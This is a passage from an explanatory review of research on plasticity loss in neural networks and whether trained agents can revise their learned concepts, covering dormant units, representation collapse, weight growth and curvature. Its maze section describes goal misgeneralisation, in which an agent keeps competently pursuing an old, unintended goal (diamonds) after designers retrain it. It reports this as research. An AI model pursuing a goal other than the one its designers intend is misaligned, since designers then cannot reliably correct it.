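# Can Trained Agents Still Revise Their Ontology Once Early Representations Harden?

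## What does it mean for a trained agent to revise its ontology?

In philosophy, an ontology is an inventory of what exists. For an artificial agent, it is the set of concepts the agent uses to represent the world. One agent might distinguish a cross from a plus sign, while another might only distinguish red things from everything else. An agent built on a neural network learns its concepts during training, and early training strongly influences which ones it learns. Revising the ontology means changing those concepts later, either because the world has changed or because the designers want the agent to pursue something other than what it learnt to pursue. Designers usually attempt this by training the network further. Whether that works depends on how further training changes the network internally.

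### How a network learns

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called weights. The input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, goes into a first layer of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The units' outputs go into the next layer, and so on. The units' values for a given input are the network's representation of that input, and a feature is an aspect of the input that the network has learnt to detect and use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, describes an image classifier whose early layers detect edges while its deeper layers respond to increasingly complex patterns.

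The last layer usually does something much simpler. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split a network into a representation φ, which covers everything up to the next-to-last layer, and a set of output weights W:

V(s) = φ₁(s)W₁ + φ₂(s)W₂ + φ₃(s)W₃ + …

Here, s is the input, φᵢ(s) is the strength of feature i in that input, and Wᵢ is that feature's weight in the output V. A network can therefore change its answers by re-weighting its existing features or by altering them, but only altering them revises the ontology.

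Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the output weights and the features at the same time. It computes a loss such as ½(V − y)², where y is the target for the output V, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step. For this loss, the slope with respect to an output weight Wᵢ is (V − y)φᵢ, and the slope with respect to the feature φᵢ is (V − y)Wᵢ, which training then passes back to the earlier layers. Both slopes contain the error V − y, so the weights stop changing once the error is zero, even if the features that removed it are odd. A feature whose output weight is zero also gets no correction until that weight changes. Gradient descent therefore builds new features where the existing ones leave errors, and a network is under little pressure to improve a feature that already works well enough.

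In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy assigns probabilities to the actions available in each state. Its value function estimates the total future reward from a state, with each reward discounted by a factor γ for every step of delay. No one supplies the true values, so many agents train on their own estimates. The target for one state is then the reward just received plus γ times the network's current estimate for the next state. This target changes as the network learns, and the states the agent visits change as its policy improves. Such changes in the data or targets are called non-stationarity, which is common in reinforcement learning even when the environment itself does not change.

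Many agents also keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they train on repeatedly. The replay ratio is the number of training updates per step of new experience. Klein and colleagues give 0.25 for DQN, known for playing Atari games, and 1 for SAC, a common choice for controlling simulated robots. Ratios of four or more are now common among the best agents, according to *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025). Agents can keep training on old data for a long time. With DQN's settings and a buffer of a million steps, the oldest experience comes from a policy 250,000 updates behind the current one, according to *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020).

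### Features are not quite concepts

Describing a network as having an ontology treats its features as concepts, which they match only loosely. Researchers have not agreed on what a feature is. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) considers three definitions: any function of the input, a concept that people would understand, and a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a unit. It leans only weakly towards the third. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so one cannot list a network's concepts by inspecting its units one at a time.

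A feature can also substitute for a concept in training without matching it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) mentions image models that recognise elephants by the texture of their hide, and fish by the fingers of the people holding them. A finger detector and the concept "fish" pick out the same images among photographs of anglers with their catch, but not among photographs taken under water. What a feature distinguishes therefore depends on the range of inputs, and an observer who has seen only the training range may misname it.

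### A red diamond, then a red cross

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in eight-by-eight mazes, which the agents see as images. In the simplest version, each maze holds one goal object with a fixed colour and shape. Reaching it gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode, while every other move gives −0.1. Episodes end after 200 steps if the agent hasn't reached the goal. The network reduces the image to 512 features, which feed two output layers, one for the policy (up, down, left, right) and one for the value function. The training algorithm, PPO, makes a few passes over each batch of new experience and then discards it, so no replay buffer preserves experience with old goals.

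One agent trained for three million steps in mazes with a red diamond, then for three million more in mazes with a red cross. To find out what it had learnt to pursue, Brown and Young put it in mazes with two objects and counted how often it reached each one first, over 100 episodes per pair. In this sense, an agent "values" an object if it tends to go to that object when it could go elsewhere.

An agent trained only on red diamonds strongly favoured red things and weakly favoured diamonds. An agent trained only on red crosses strongly favoured crosses. The agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses valued red more than it had before the second stage, but valued crosses much less than the agent trained only on red crosses. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, but the pattern held on average across their two-stage agents whose goals shared a colour or shape. The evidence is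 behavioural, since nobody looked inside the network for a "red" feature.

Suppose the designers had wanted an agent that fetches crosses and leaves diamonds alone. Further training could let them down in three ways.

The agent might be unable to fit the new data. When the cross replaces the diamond, its reward falls and stays low, although a fresh network would master the task in the same three million steps. This is loss of plasticity, and the remedy has to change the network, for example by resetting some of its weights to random values. But low reward alone doesn't establish loss of plasticity. An agent may also fail because it explores too little to find the new goal, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) notes, and then even a fully plastic network would have no reward to learn from.

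The agent might also fit the new data with old features. It collects every red cross by heading for red, and so earns full reward. A fresh network trained on the same mazes learns to value crosses, but in this agent the old "red" feature leaves so little error that nothing pushes the network towards shape. Helping the network fit new targets would not solve this, because it already fits them. The remedy has to make training rebuild features that seem good enough. One candidate, from *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), is to raise the effective learning rate (roughly, the size of the steps relative to the size of the weights) again late in training, which can bring back many of the conditions under which networks form features early on.

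Or the agent might learn all about crosses, earn full reward, and still value diamonds. No second-stage maze contains a diamond, so valuing them doesn't reduce the agent's reward, and training puts no particular pressure on the agent to stop. This is a case of goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of a goal that matched the intended one only in training. To fix it, the designers need a distinguishing environment, such as a maze that holds both objects and rewards only reaching the cross, but they have to guess that diamonds are the thing to include. Resetting the whole network would remove both the preference for diamonds and the agent's skill at mazes, and the fresh network would then form its own unintended preferences, perhaps for crosses of any colour.

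These failures can occur together. For example, an agent that reaches crosses by heading for red will also go for a red diamond. The failures still need separate treatment because a remedy for one can leave the others unchanged, and only the failure to fit shows up in the reward curve.

### What changes, and where

The maze experiment changes what the designers want but not the world. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) did the reverse. They trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk forwards and changed the friction of the floor every two million steps. The task stayed the same, but the ant had to relearn how to walk. When the friction changes, the old gait brings less reward, and that drop is itself a training signal. A change in the designers' wishes produces no such signal until they rewrite the reward, and then only in situations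 where the old and new goals call for different behaviour. The two kinds of change can also interact. If an agent replaces the concepts in which its goal was stated, the goal may no longer be well defined, which is known as an ontological crisis.

Where the revision takes place also matters. Developers of large language models usually freeze the weights before release, as Dohare and colleagues describe. Such a model can still adapt to its context, the text it is currently processing. For example, a coding agent can pick up the conventions of an unfamiliar codebase from a long prompt. This changes the activations but not the weights, so the model processes the new material using mechanisms it learned in training, and the adjustment is lost when the context is removed. Revision in the weights lasts and can create new features. The maze agent processes a single image at a time and has no memory,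 so it can revise its ontology only through changes to its weights.

### Stability and plasticity

The stability-plasticity dilemma is that a network that learns easily also easily overwrites what it has already learned. Stability is the retention of performance on earlier tasks, and plasticity is the ability to learn from new data. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) defines plasticity more precisely as the ability to improve on new data within a fixed training budget. Too little stability leads to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills, while too little plasticity makes learning new ones slow or unsuccessful. A network can have both problems.

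Most work on forgetting assumes that old knowledge is worth keeping. Revising an agent's ontology requires a more selective approach. The maze agent should keep its knowledge of walls and routes but lose its attachment to diamonds, and gradient descent has no label that separates the two. According to Dohare and colleagues, the common way to incorporate a lot of new data has been to discard the network and train a new one on the old and new data together, which avoids the problem. For a large language model, this can cost millions of dollars each time.

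The more direct of the two main ways to measure plasticity is to give the network a long sequence of tasks and record how well it learns each one as it arrives. The tasks have to be equally hard, or a falling score may mean only that the later ones were harder. Dohare and colleagues therefore paired up the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to make half a million tasks such as telling cats from houses. In another experiment they added new classes to the old ones five at a time. They could not keep the difficulty constant there, so they compared the network with one retrained from scratch at every stage. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark for groups of agents, instead repeats the same tasks and compares the learning curves, but the agent's memory of earlier rounds may hide a decline in its ability to learn. Average accuracy over all the tasks so far also mixes new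 learning with retention, as *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) points out. In reinforcement learning, a poor score may reflect poor data, because the agent gathers its own. Most of these sequences switch abruptly from one task to the next, and *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) examines whether the abruptness itself causes part of the loss.

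The alternative is a probe. At intervals the researcher copies the network, trains the copy for a fixed number of steps on a task outside the normal training, notes how well it does, and throws the copy away. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, gave the copy 2,000 steps to fit the target

g(x) = a + sin(10⁵ · f(x; ω₀)),

where f(x; ω₀) is the output of a randomly initialised network and a is the average output of the network under test. The factor of 100,000 makes the sine swing so fast that the target is close to a random function of the input. For an agent, the question that such a probe answers is roughly how well the network could learn the values that go with a reward function picked at random, as *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) explains. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the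 Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, report the result as a fraction,

plasticity = (loss before − loss after) / loss before,

and scatter the targets around the network's own current outputs, which keeps the starting loss about the same from one probe to the next.

A probe avoids the need for equally hard tasks, but the result depends on which probe is used. Lyle and colleagues concede that other targets might give other numbers. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, go further and treat plasticity as a property of a network and a task together. With realistic probes, earlier learning also affects the result. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested language models by training copies on Vietnamese, and found that the copies did better if the model had just been trained on English and worse if it had just been trained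 on Japanese. These differences often obscured the loss of plasticity that the test was meant to detect.

Both methods measure how well a network fits new data, but neither examines the concepts it uses. This omission matters even in ordinary supervised learning. Klein and colleagues cite experiments in which networks previously trained on changing data still reached high accuracy on their new training set but did worse on fresh test examples. It matters more in the mazes, where Brown and Young found agents whose reward did not dip when the goal object changed, because the new object had a feature they were already pursuing. Such an agent looks perfectly plastic when judged by its reward on each new task, even though it may have learnt almost nothing about crosses.

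## Do networks lose the ability to learn as training goes on?

Networks usually keep their ability to learn over a handful of tasks, and earlier training often gives them a head start. Over hundreds or thousands of tasks, standard networks often learn new material worse than a fresh network would. The clearest evidence comes from image classification, where the experimenter decides exactly what data the network sees. Performance also declines in agents trained by reinforcement learning, but this can happen for several reasons besides a loss of the ability to learn, and in 2026 researchers traced much of the best-known decline to one of them.

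### Two classes at a time

Dohare and colleagues trained a network on their two-class ImageNet tasks one after another. Each task had 600 training images and 100 test images per class, and the network made 250 passes over the training images. Between tasks, they set the weights into the two output units to zero and kept all the other weights, so the network started each new task with the features it had learned on earlier ones.

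On early tasks, the network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, accuracy had fallen substantially at every learning rate tested. An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), reported a fall from 89% to 77%, about the level of a linear network. A linear network has no hidden layers, so it can only weight the pixels directly. Guessing would score 50%, so the deep network was still learning, but its features gave it almost no advantage over raw pixels. One of the researchers independently reproduced the result to check that it did not come from a bug.

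The decline was milder when the network kept training on old data. In the experiment with a growing set of classes, an 18-layer network was trained on increasingly many classes from CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled photographs, until it had all 100. It kept training on the earlier classes, so forgetting them can't explain a drop in accuracy. Up to 40 classes, it did better than a network retrained from scratch on the same classes. Then it fell behind, and by 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower. Dohare and colleagues compare this to the loss in accuracy from removing batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales the values inside each layer. They expect little harm when a developer trains a network on one large dataset and then adjusts it on a few smaller ones, which is a common practice.

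Two years before the *Nature* paper, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, had defined a network's capacity by a probe like those in the previous section. It is the error that remains after the probe, averaged over random target functions f and inputs x:

C = E_f E_x [(g(x; θ′) − f(x))²]

Here, θ′ stands for the weights of the network g after the probe. A higher C means less capacity, so "capacity loss" is a rise in C over training. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, using the outputs of a random network as targets, and replaced that random network 30 times. The error left at the end of each round grew, most in small networks. They also gave Atari agents saved at different points in training 50,000 steps each to fit random targets. Later copies did "modestly worse" than earlier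 ones in most games. This decline is much milder than the one on ImageNet, but each agent had played only one game.

### The ant and the Atari agents

The results were more dramatic for the ant-like robot from the previous section, which has to relearn its gait whenever the friction changes. Trained with standard PPO, it walked well for the first two million steps, did worse after the friction first changed, and kept getting worse with later changes. Dohare and colleagues averaged these results over 100 runs, a large number for this field.

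They then held the friction constant, and the ant's performance still collapsed after rising for about three million steps. After 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode. Most experiments with such robots stop at around three million steps, which may be why few people had noticed the collapse. Dohare and colleagues attribute it to both forgetting and loss of plasticity, because the ant lost a gait it had already learnt and then could not relearn it.

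In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained agents repeatedly on the same sequence of tasks. Their main agent, Rainbow, a stronger descendant of DQN, played five Atari games in rotation, switching every 20 million frames, for a billion frames in total. Its replay buffer held only one million frames, so experience from the previous game soon disappeared. In most games, the agent learned more slowly and finished with a lower score each time it returned, and in some it eventually stopped improving at all. DQN declined in the same way over ten games.

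The comparison with a fresh agent is weaker than it looks in the plots. Abbas and colleagues recorded how a new agent did on its first visit to each game and copied that curve across all later visits, instead of running an agent that they reset at every switch. They also ran each experiment only five times, because a run could last more than a month. They warn that their results show that such failures can happen, not that they always will.

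Still, one of their measurements makes poor exploration an unlikely explanation, because the rotating agent had plenty of errors to learn from but its weights changed little. By its tenth visit to the game Alien, its prediction error had grown, yet its weights moved only a fifth as far as on the first visit. In an agent that played only Alien for the same number of frames, the weights still moved three quarters as far.

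Milder changes did less harm. When Abbas and colleagues switched between modes of a single game, they found clear loss of plasticity only in Breakout, where some modes let the player catch or steer the ball. In Freeway, the agent recovered faster each time it returned to a mode and beat its earlier scores. In Space Invaders, it kept performing well in all modes but one.

### How a fixed environment produces moving targets

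The constant-friction ant's training data changed even though its task did not. Early on, the ant often ends an episode by jumping too high, so the network trains mostly on short, failed episodes. Once the ant can walk, the network trains on long walks. The value of each state also changes as the policy improves, because it depends on what the agent will do next.

Agents that train on their own estimates also face targets that change as they learn. For example, an agent might learn the values of five squares in a corridor, with a reward of 1 for leaving at the far end and a discount factor γ of 0.9. All the estimates start at zero. In the first round of updates, only the last square has a non-zero target, which is 1. Once the network has learnt that value, the square before it gets a target of 0.9, and over the next three rounds the squares further back get targets of 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66.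 The target for the first square stays at 0 for four rounds and then jumps to 0.66, although the corridor has not changed.

During the first round, the network correctly treats the first four squares as the same, but later it has to tell them apart. Lyle and colleagues suspect this is where the damage occurs. Training tends to give similar features to inputs with similar targets, which may help on the current targets but makes it harder to separate the inputs when their targets diverge.

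Designers slow these changes down. DQN computes its targets with an older copy of the network, which it updates only occasionally, and its replay buffer mixes old experience with new. According to Dohare and colleagues, a large buffer can hide the effect of new data, so loss of plasticity matters most for agents such as PPO that keep little or no old experience.

### What researchers found when they looked again

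Recent work has confirmed that reinforcement-learning agents can stop learning. In *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026), a standard PPO agent lost its ability to learn over time as it rotated through four miniature Atari games for 20 cycles, with 15 million steps per visit. But the explanation for some of the failures has changed, especially for the ant's.

The ant picks each action at random from a bell curve. The network sets its centre μ, and a separate learnt quantity σ sets its width. As training goes on, σ shrinks and the ant varies its actions less. This also affects the updates. For a single action a, the logarithm of its probability is

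log π(a) = −(a − μ)² / 2σ² + terms without μ,

so its slope with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ². Actions typically land about σ away from μ, which makes the slope roughly 1/σ, and the curvature has size 1/σ². As σ approaches zero both grow without limit, and a learning rate that used to be safe starts to overshoot.

Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this for PPO's actual objective and then repeated the changing-friction experiment with 100 random seeds. The reward collapsed again, and σ collapsed with it. In the original experiments, L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, had prevented the collapse. When they recorded how σ changed under that penalty and imposed the same schedule on standard PPO without the penalty, the ant did about as well as it had with it. In a separate test,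 they trained a robot arm to reach for targets, locked one of its joints and trained it further. Resetting σ alone let the arm solve the altered task within 100 rounds of training, far ahead of agents that kept a small σ.

Much of the ant's failure therefore seems to happen because the agent has nearly stopped trying new actions and its updates have become unstable. Grieco and colleagues say that σ can fully explain why the usual remedies work. That seems right for this benchmark, but σ can't fully explain them elsewhere. An image classifier has no σ, and neither do the Atari agents that Abbas and colleagues studied, which choose from a short list of moves. Even for the ant, unstable updates were only part of the problem. Shrinking the learning rate in proportion to σ² prevented the collapse but left the reward slightly above 2,000, while other methods reached about 4,000.

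A learning curve can also flatten for reasons other than lost plasticity. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) trained PPO to control 512 different robot bodies, and its performance leveled off well below what it could achieve. The policy was changing too much after each batch of noisy experience, so it bounced around a good solution without settling. When they kept the stalled policy closer to its recent versions, it began to improve at once and caught up with agents that had trained that way from the start. With more than a million copies of the environment running in parallel, their agent kept improving for a trillion steps in a physics game called Kinetix, so very long training on shifting data doesn't have to stop a network from learning.

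In other cases the agent may lack information. In *Forager*, Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built a grid world where an agent collects mushrooms but sees only the squares around it, and where a mushroom's value can change over time. Agents without memory lost plasticity, and the known remedies helped somewhat. Memory helped more, although even agents with memory did worse than simple search strategies. To an agent without memory, a world with hidden regularities can look like one that keeps changing, so the agent has to relearn what it could have kept track of. Its main problem may then be that its representation is missing a variable.

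Bordne and Biedenkapp trained SAC agents to control three simulated bodies, each agent on a single task for a million steps. They added random noise to the agents' observations or actions and measured the plasticity of their value networks throughout training. On the four-legged robot, most of the runs that never beat random behaviour had lost nearly all their plasticity, and more noise produced more such runs. The link between failure and plasticity loss was weaker on the humanoid, where many agents failed under heavy noise with only mild plasticity loss. On the easiest body, a two-legged walker, noise left the networks more plastic, and the more plastic agents scored slightly worse.

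Two of Bordne and Biedenkapp's findings don't fit a slow decline. In the hardest settings, plasticity fell most very early in training. And on the four-legged robot under heavy noise, the standard agent's value estimates exploded, which can happen because the network's own estimates feed into its targets. They consider this instability the main failure there, and it may itself destroy plasticity. Their conclusion that noise and loss of plasticity reinforce each other is plausible, but a correlation across runs can't establish which came first.

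### Are the abrupt switches to blame?

Tasks in real environments seldom change abruptly. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou first tested abrupt changes by giving images of digits random labels and drawing new labels for every task. An ordinary network's training accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks.

Then they changed the labels gradually. To change an image's label from 3 to 7, they moved its target from a certain 3 to an even spread over all ten digits, then to a certain 7. Accuracy stayed close to perfect when each step covered 2% of the way. It still dropped badly when each step covered half the way, though less than with a sudden switch. They argue that a small change to the task only slightly moves the good solution the network has found, so gradient descent can follow it, while a large change may leave the network stuck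 at a poor one. They prove this only for changes that gently distort a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, which is a strong assumption for a neural network. But the experiments support their warning that current benchmarks may exaggerate the problem.

Gradual change doesn't always protect a network, though. Dohare and colleagues also trained small networks on strings of bits in which one slow-changing bit flipped at intervals, while the rule for the correct answers stayed the same. The error eventually rose with all six activation functions they tested, and with two common ones it reached the level of a linear network. These networks had only five hidden units, while the rule came from a network with 100, so they could never fit everything at once and had to keep adjusting. Gradual change may be safe mainly for networks with spare capacity.

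The single-task agents are also evidence that task switches are not the only cause of plasticity loss. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney's Atari agents and Bordne and Biedenkapp's robots lost plasticity without any switch. Abrupt changes make the loss worse, but agents can produce enough change by themselves to cause it. Designers usually rewrite a reward abruptly. They could phase the new reward in, but this would mean training the agent for longer on the goal they want to remove.

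### Learning rate, size and optimiser

None of the three learning rates that Dohare and colleagues plotted kept the ImageNet network from declining. With the largest, 0.01, the network did best on the first two tasks but ended below the linear network. With 0.001 and 0.0001, it improved for a while before declining, and ended slightly above the linear network. A developer who tuned the learning rate on the first two tasks would have picked the one that ended worst. Tang and colleagues list poor tuning among the suspected causes of plasticity loss in general.

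Larger networks lose less of their ability to learn. Lyle and colleagues found that networks with about a million weights for 1,000 images got better at fitting new targets over the course of training, though they tested only 30 targets. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on 150 versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels of all 60,000 images scrambled in a new way. Their largest network had 10,000 units in each of three hidden layers, or roughly 200 million weights (more than 3,000 per image). It still lost some plasticity, though less than the smaller ones. With 2,000 units per layer, performance declined across tasks even when the scrambling changed only once every million examples.

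The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, matters a great deal. Adam, the default in reinforcement learning, divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. With the usual settings, the first average covers roughly the last 10 steps and the second roughly the last 1,000. If steady gradients suddenly become a hundred times larger, then ten steps later the first average has mostly caught up but the second has not, so Adam's steps are about six and a half times their normal size. If both averages cover about 100 steps, the steps at that point are about a third of their normal size.

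This second setting made the ant's updates much smaller and delayed its decline, but did not stop it. Adam also did far worse than plain gradient descent on the scrambled digits. *SingularClip* (2026) describes a related problem in which Adam's averages still contain gradients from the old task after a switch, and these may point the wrong way for the new one. Such failures come from the optimiser's records and settings, so a developer can address them without changing the network's features.

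### What the curves measure

All these experiments measure how fast a network learns or how well it does in the end. A fixed training budget makes the two hard to tell apart, because a network that needs twice as long can get the same score as one that would never succeed. Performance is also an indirect measure of plasticity. *AltNet* (2025) uses it because nobody has identified the underlying cause, and the ant example shows how poorly it can track plasticity.

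None of these scores shows which concepts the network uses. Random labels have no concept behind them, so a network can only memorise which image has which label. When the friction changes, the ant needs a new gait but not obviously new concepts. The growing set of CIFAR-100 classes comes closer to testing concepts. The network beat a freshly trained one for the first 40 classes, presumably because features from earlier classes were useful for later ones, but those features need not have been the right ones. A network that had learnt to recognise sharks by the blue water around them could use the same cue to tell dolphins from squirrels, and would still score well on ordinary test photographs.

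## What changes inside a network that stops learning?

Learning curves can show that a network has stopped learning, but not why. Dohare and colleagues looked inside their declining networks and found that more and more units gave the same output for every input, the weights grew, and the representation used fewer independent directions. Other researchers have identified changes in the curvature of the loss, weaker gradients from new data, and updates that disturb the outputs for unrelated inputs. These changes often appear together, so finding one in a failing network doesn't show that it caused the failure. Experiments that alter only one of them are better evidence.

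### Dormant units

A unit that outputs zero for every input has also stopped learning. The gradient for its outgoing weights is proportional to its output, so it is zero. Most networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative sums with zero. A small change to the unit's incoming weights therefore leaves its output at zero, so those weights get no gradient either.

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give each unit a score:

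score = unit's mean absolute activation / average of this quantity over its layer

Suppose four units in a layer have mean absolute activations of 4, 3, 0.9 and 0.1. Dividing each by the layer's average of 2 gives scores of 2, 1.5, 0.45 and 0.05. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ, and dead only if its score is exactly zero. Sokar and colleagues used τ values of both 0.1 and 0.025. The fourth unit is dormant at 0.1 but not at 0.025.

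"The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning" reports that the share of dead units rose throughout training in DQN agents playing Atari games. To find out why, the researchers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. The number of dead units fell when the labels stayed fixed, but jumped each time the researchers shuffled them. Dead units also accumulated in agents trained on a fixed set of recorded games, where the inputs could not change. Their number fell only when the researchers replaced the agent's moving targets with fixed random ones. Changing targets therefore seem to matter more than changing inputs.

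*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* explains the jumps. When the labels change, a network that has memorised the old ones is confidently wrong about most images. It first has to lower its confidence on all of them, so the updates tend to push a unit's input in the same direction for every image. The updates are also large because the errors are large. Some units end up with a negative input for every image and die. Others end up with a positive input for every image, which a ReLU passes through unchanged. These "zombie" units still pass on gradients, but they only compute a weighted sum, which limits the network to simpler functions. Some units recover as the network fits the new labels.

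Sokar and colleagues removed dormant units during training, and the agents did just as well without them. The units were therefore doing nothing useful at the time, but the result doesn't show whether the agents would have needed them later. They also trained an agent with many dormant units to copy a better agent's outputs. The agent with dormant units got worse as training went on, while a fresh network kept improving, but the two networks differed in much more than their dormant units.

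The most direct test was ReDo, a procedure that gives dormant units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. Resetting only dead units leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Agents with ReDo scored higher, especially at high replay ratios, where dormancy was worst, so unused units are probably part of the problem for these agents. But ReDo also supplies new random features, which could help a network that had declined for some other reason.

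Dormancy can't explain every case of plasticity loss. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) lists it among the explanations that fail, because networks with leaky ReLU units, which let part of a negative input through, lost plasticity without the predicted change in dormancy. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) reports almost no dormant units on two of its benchmarks.

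### Representation collapse

Even if all its units are active, a network may represent different inputs in nearly the same way. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with a matrix that has a row for each input and a column for each feature. Its singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, measure how strongly the representation uses each of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the smallest k for which

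(σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (sum of all singular values) ≥ 0.99.

For example, suppose a healthy network represents a red diamond as (1, 0) and a red cross as (0, 1). Both singular values are 1, so the effective rank is 2. A collapsed network represents the diamond as (1, 0) and the cross as (1, 0.01), because one feature responds to red and the other barely responds to shape. Its singular values are about 1.414 and 0.007. The larger makes up 99.5% of their total, so the effective rank is 1.

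If a new task gives the diamond a value of 0 and the cross a value of 1, the collapsed network can still produce those values with output weights of 0 and 100. But gradient descent takes a long time to find these weights. With fixed features and a learning rate of 0.5, it removes the error that the two objects share in about one step, but needs about 28,000 steps to halve the error in the difference between their values. In the healthy network, each step halves both errors.

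Kumar and colleagues found that agents trained on recorded Atari games had collapsed severely, using only 20 to 100 of their 512 available directions. The collapse disappeared when they trained the network on the rewards that followed each state instead of on its own estimates. In a simple grid world, the collapse persisted even when they started each round of fitting with a fresh network, so it can't be just damage that the weights carry over from earlier training.

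Their explanation is that gradient descent strengthens the strongest directions fastest, so the trained network tends to be slightly simpler than its targets require. Since the next targets come from this simpler network, the effect compounds. They prove versions of this for two simplified models.

Kumar and colleagues also saw how collapse can hurt in the grid world, where the true values are known. As the rank fell, re-weighting the features fitted those values less and less well. To test whether a higher rank would help, they penalised the gap between the largest and smallest squared singular values. On recorded data, this improved DQN in all 16 Atari games they tried, by a median of 74.5%. With agents that gathered their own data, it improved Rainbow by a median of 20.6% but made DQN 11.5% worse. They acknowledge that the penalty treats a symptom.

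A low rank isn't always harmful. Kumar and colleagues note that it usually helps supervised networks generalise, and *Directions of Curvature* describes networks whose rank fell early while their error stayed constant. A network that distinguishes only what its task requires may need few directions. Low rank becomes a problem when a later task requires a distinction the network has dropped.

A representation can also become lopsided without any change in the task. In *Disentangling the Causes*, networks learned random targets with a constant added, and then a new set of random targets. The larger the constant, the worse they did on the new set, because one direction in the features had come to encode the constant and was much larger than the others. Value functions naturally acquire such constants. An agent that earns a reward of 1 on every step, with a discount factor of 0.99, should predict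 a value of 100 everywhere. According to *Disentangling the Causes*, large targets alone can account for a significant share of the plasticity loss that earlier studies found in deep reinforcement learning.

### Growing weights

Weights tend to grow during training unless something limits their growth. How this growth affects the network depends on whether it uses normalisation. When a layer is followed by normalisation, multiplying all its weights by ten leaves the normalised output unchanged, because normalisation divides out the factor of ten. Only the direction of the weight vector therefore matters.

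The size of the weights still affects how fast that direction changes, as van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, showed. If the weights are ten times larger, the gradient is ten times smaller. A step of a given length also turns a vector that is ten times longer by only a tenth of the angle. Under plain gradient descent, the weights therefore turn a hundred times more slowly:

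effective learning rate = η / ‖w‖²

Adam corrects for the smaller gradient but not for the longer weight vector, so its effective learning rate is η / ‖w‖, where η is the learning rate and ‖w‖ is the vector's length (its norm). If the vector is ten times longer, the weights change direction ten times more slowly.

In *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained networks to memorise random labels for CIFAR-10 images and replaced the labels 500 times. In the network with normalisation, the weights grew, the gradients shrank and performance on new labels declined. Performance also declined in the network without normalisation, but its gradients grew until training became unstable.

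They then shrank the weights of the normalised network back to their original norm after every task, without changing their direction. This left every output the same, so the network kept its old features. Yet it continued to learn new labels as well as a fresh network, even after hundreds of tasks. The network had been struggling to learn because its weights were changing direction too slowly, not because of its old features.

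Slower turning can also be useful. In value-based agents trained on a single task, the same researchers found that some parts of the value function can be learnt only with small steps, so preventing the slowdown can make an agent worse. Weight growth also doesn't explain every failure. *Directions of Curvature* describes ReLU networks that lost plasticity after their weights had stopped growing, and linear networks that stayed plastic even as their weights kept growing.

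### Loss of curvature

The gradient gives the slope of the loss. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights, describes how that slope changes as the weights move. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. An eigenvalue near zero means the slope barely changes as the weights move in that direction.

Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, measured the eigenvalues of a network's Hessian at the start of each new task, before training on it. On the two-class ImageNet tasks, the Hessian still had a broad range of positive eigenvalues at task 50. By task 300, nearly all were close to zero and only a few isolated large ones remained. They call this spectral collapse. The more eigenvalues there were above a small threshold at the start of a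 task, the higher the network's accuracy tended to be at the end.

To explain the link, they analyse a simplified network in which each ReLU stays either on or off for a given input. After K steps, the error along a direction with eigenvalue λ is

error after K steps = (1 − ηλ)ᴷ × starting error.

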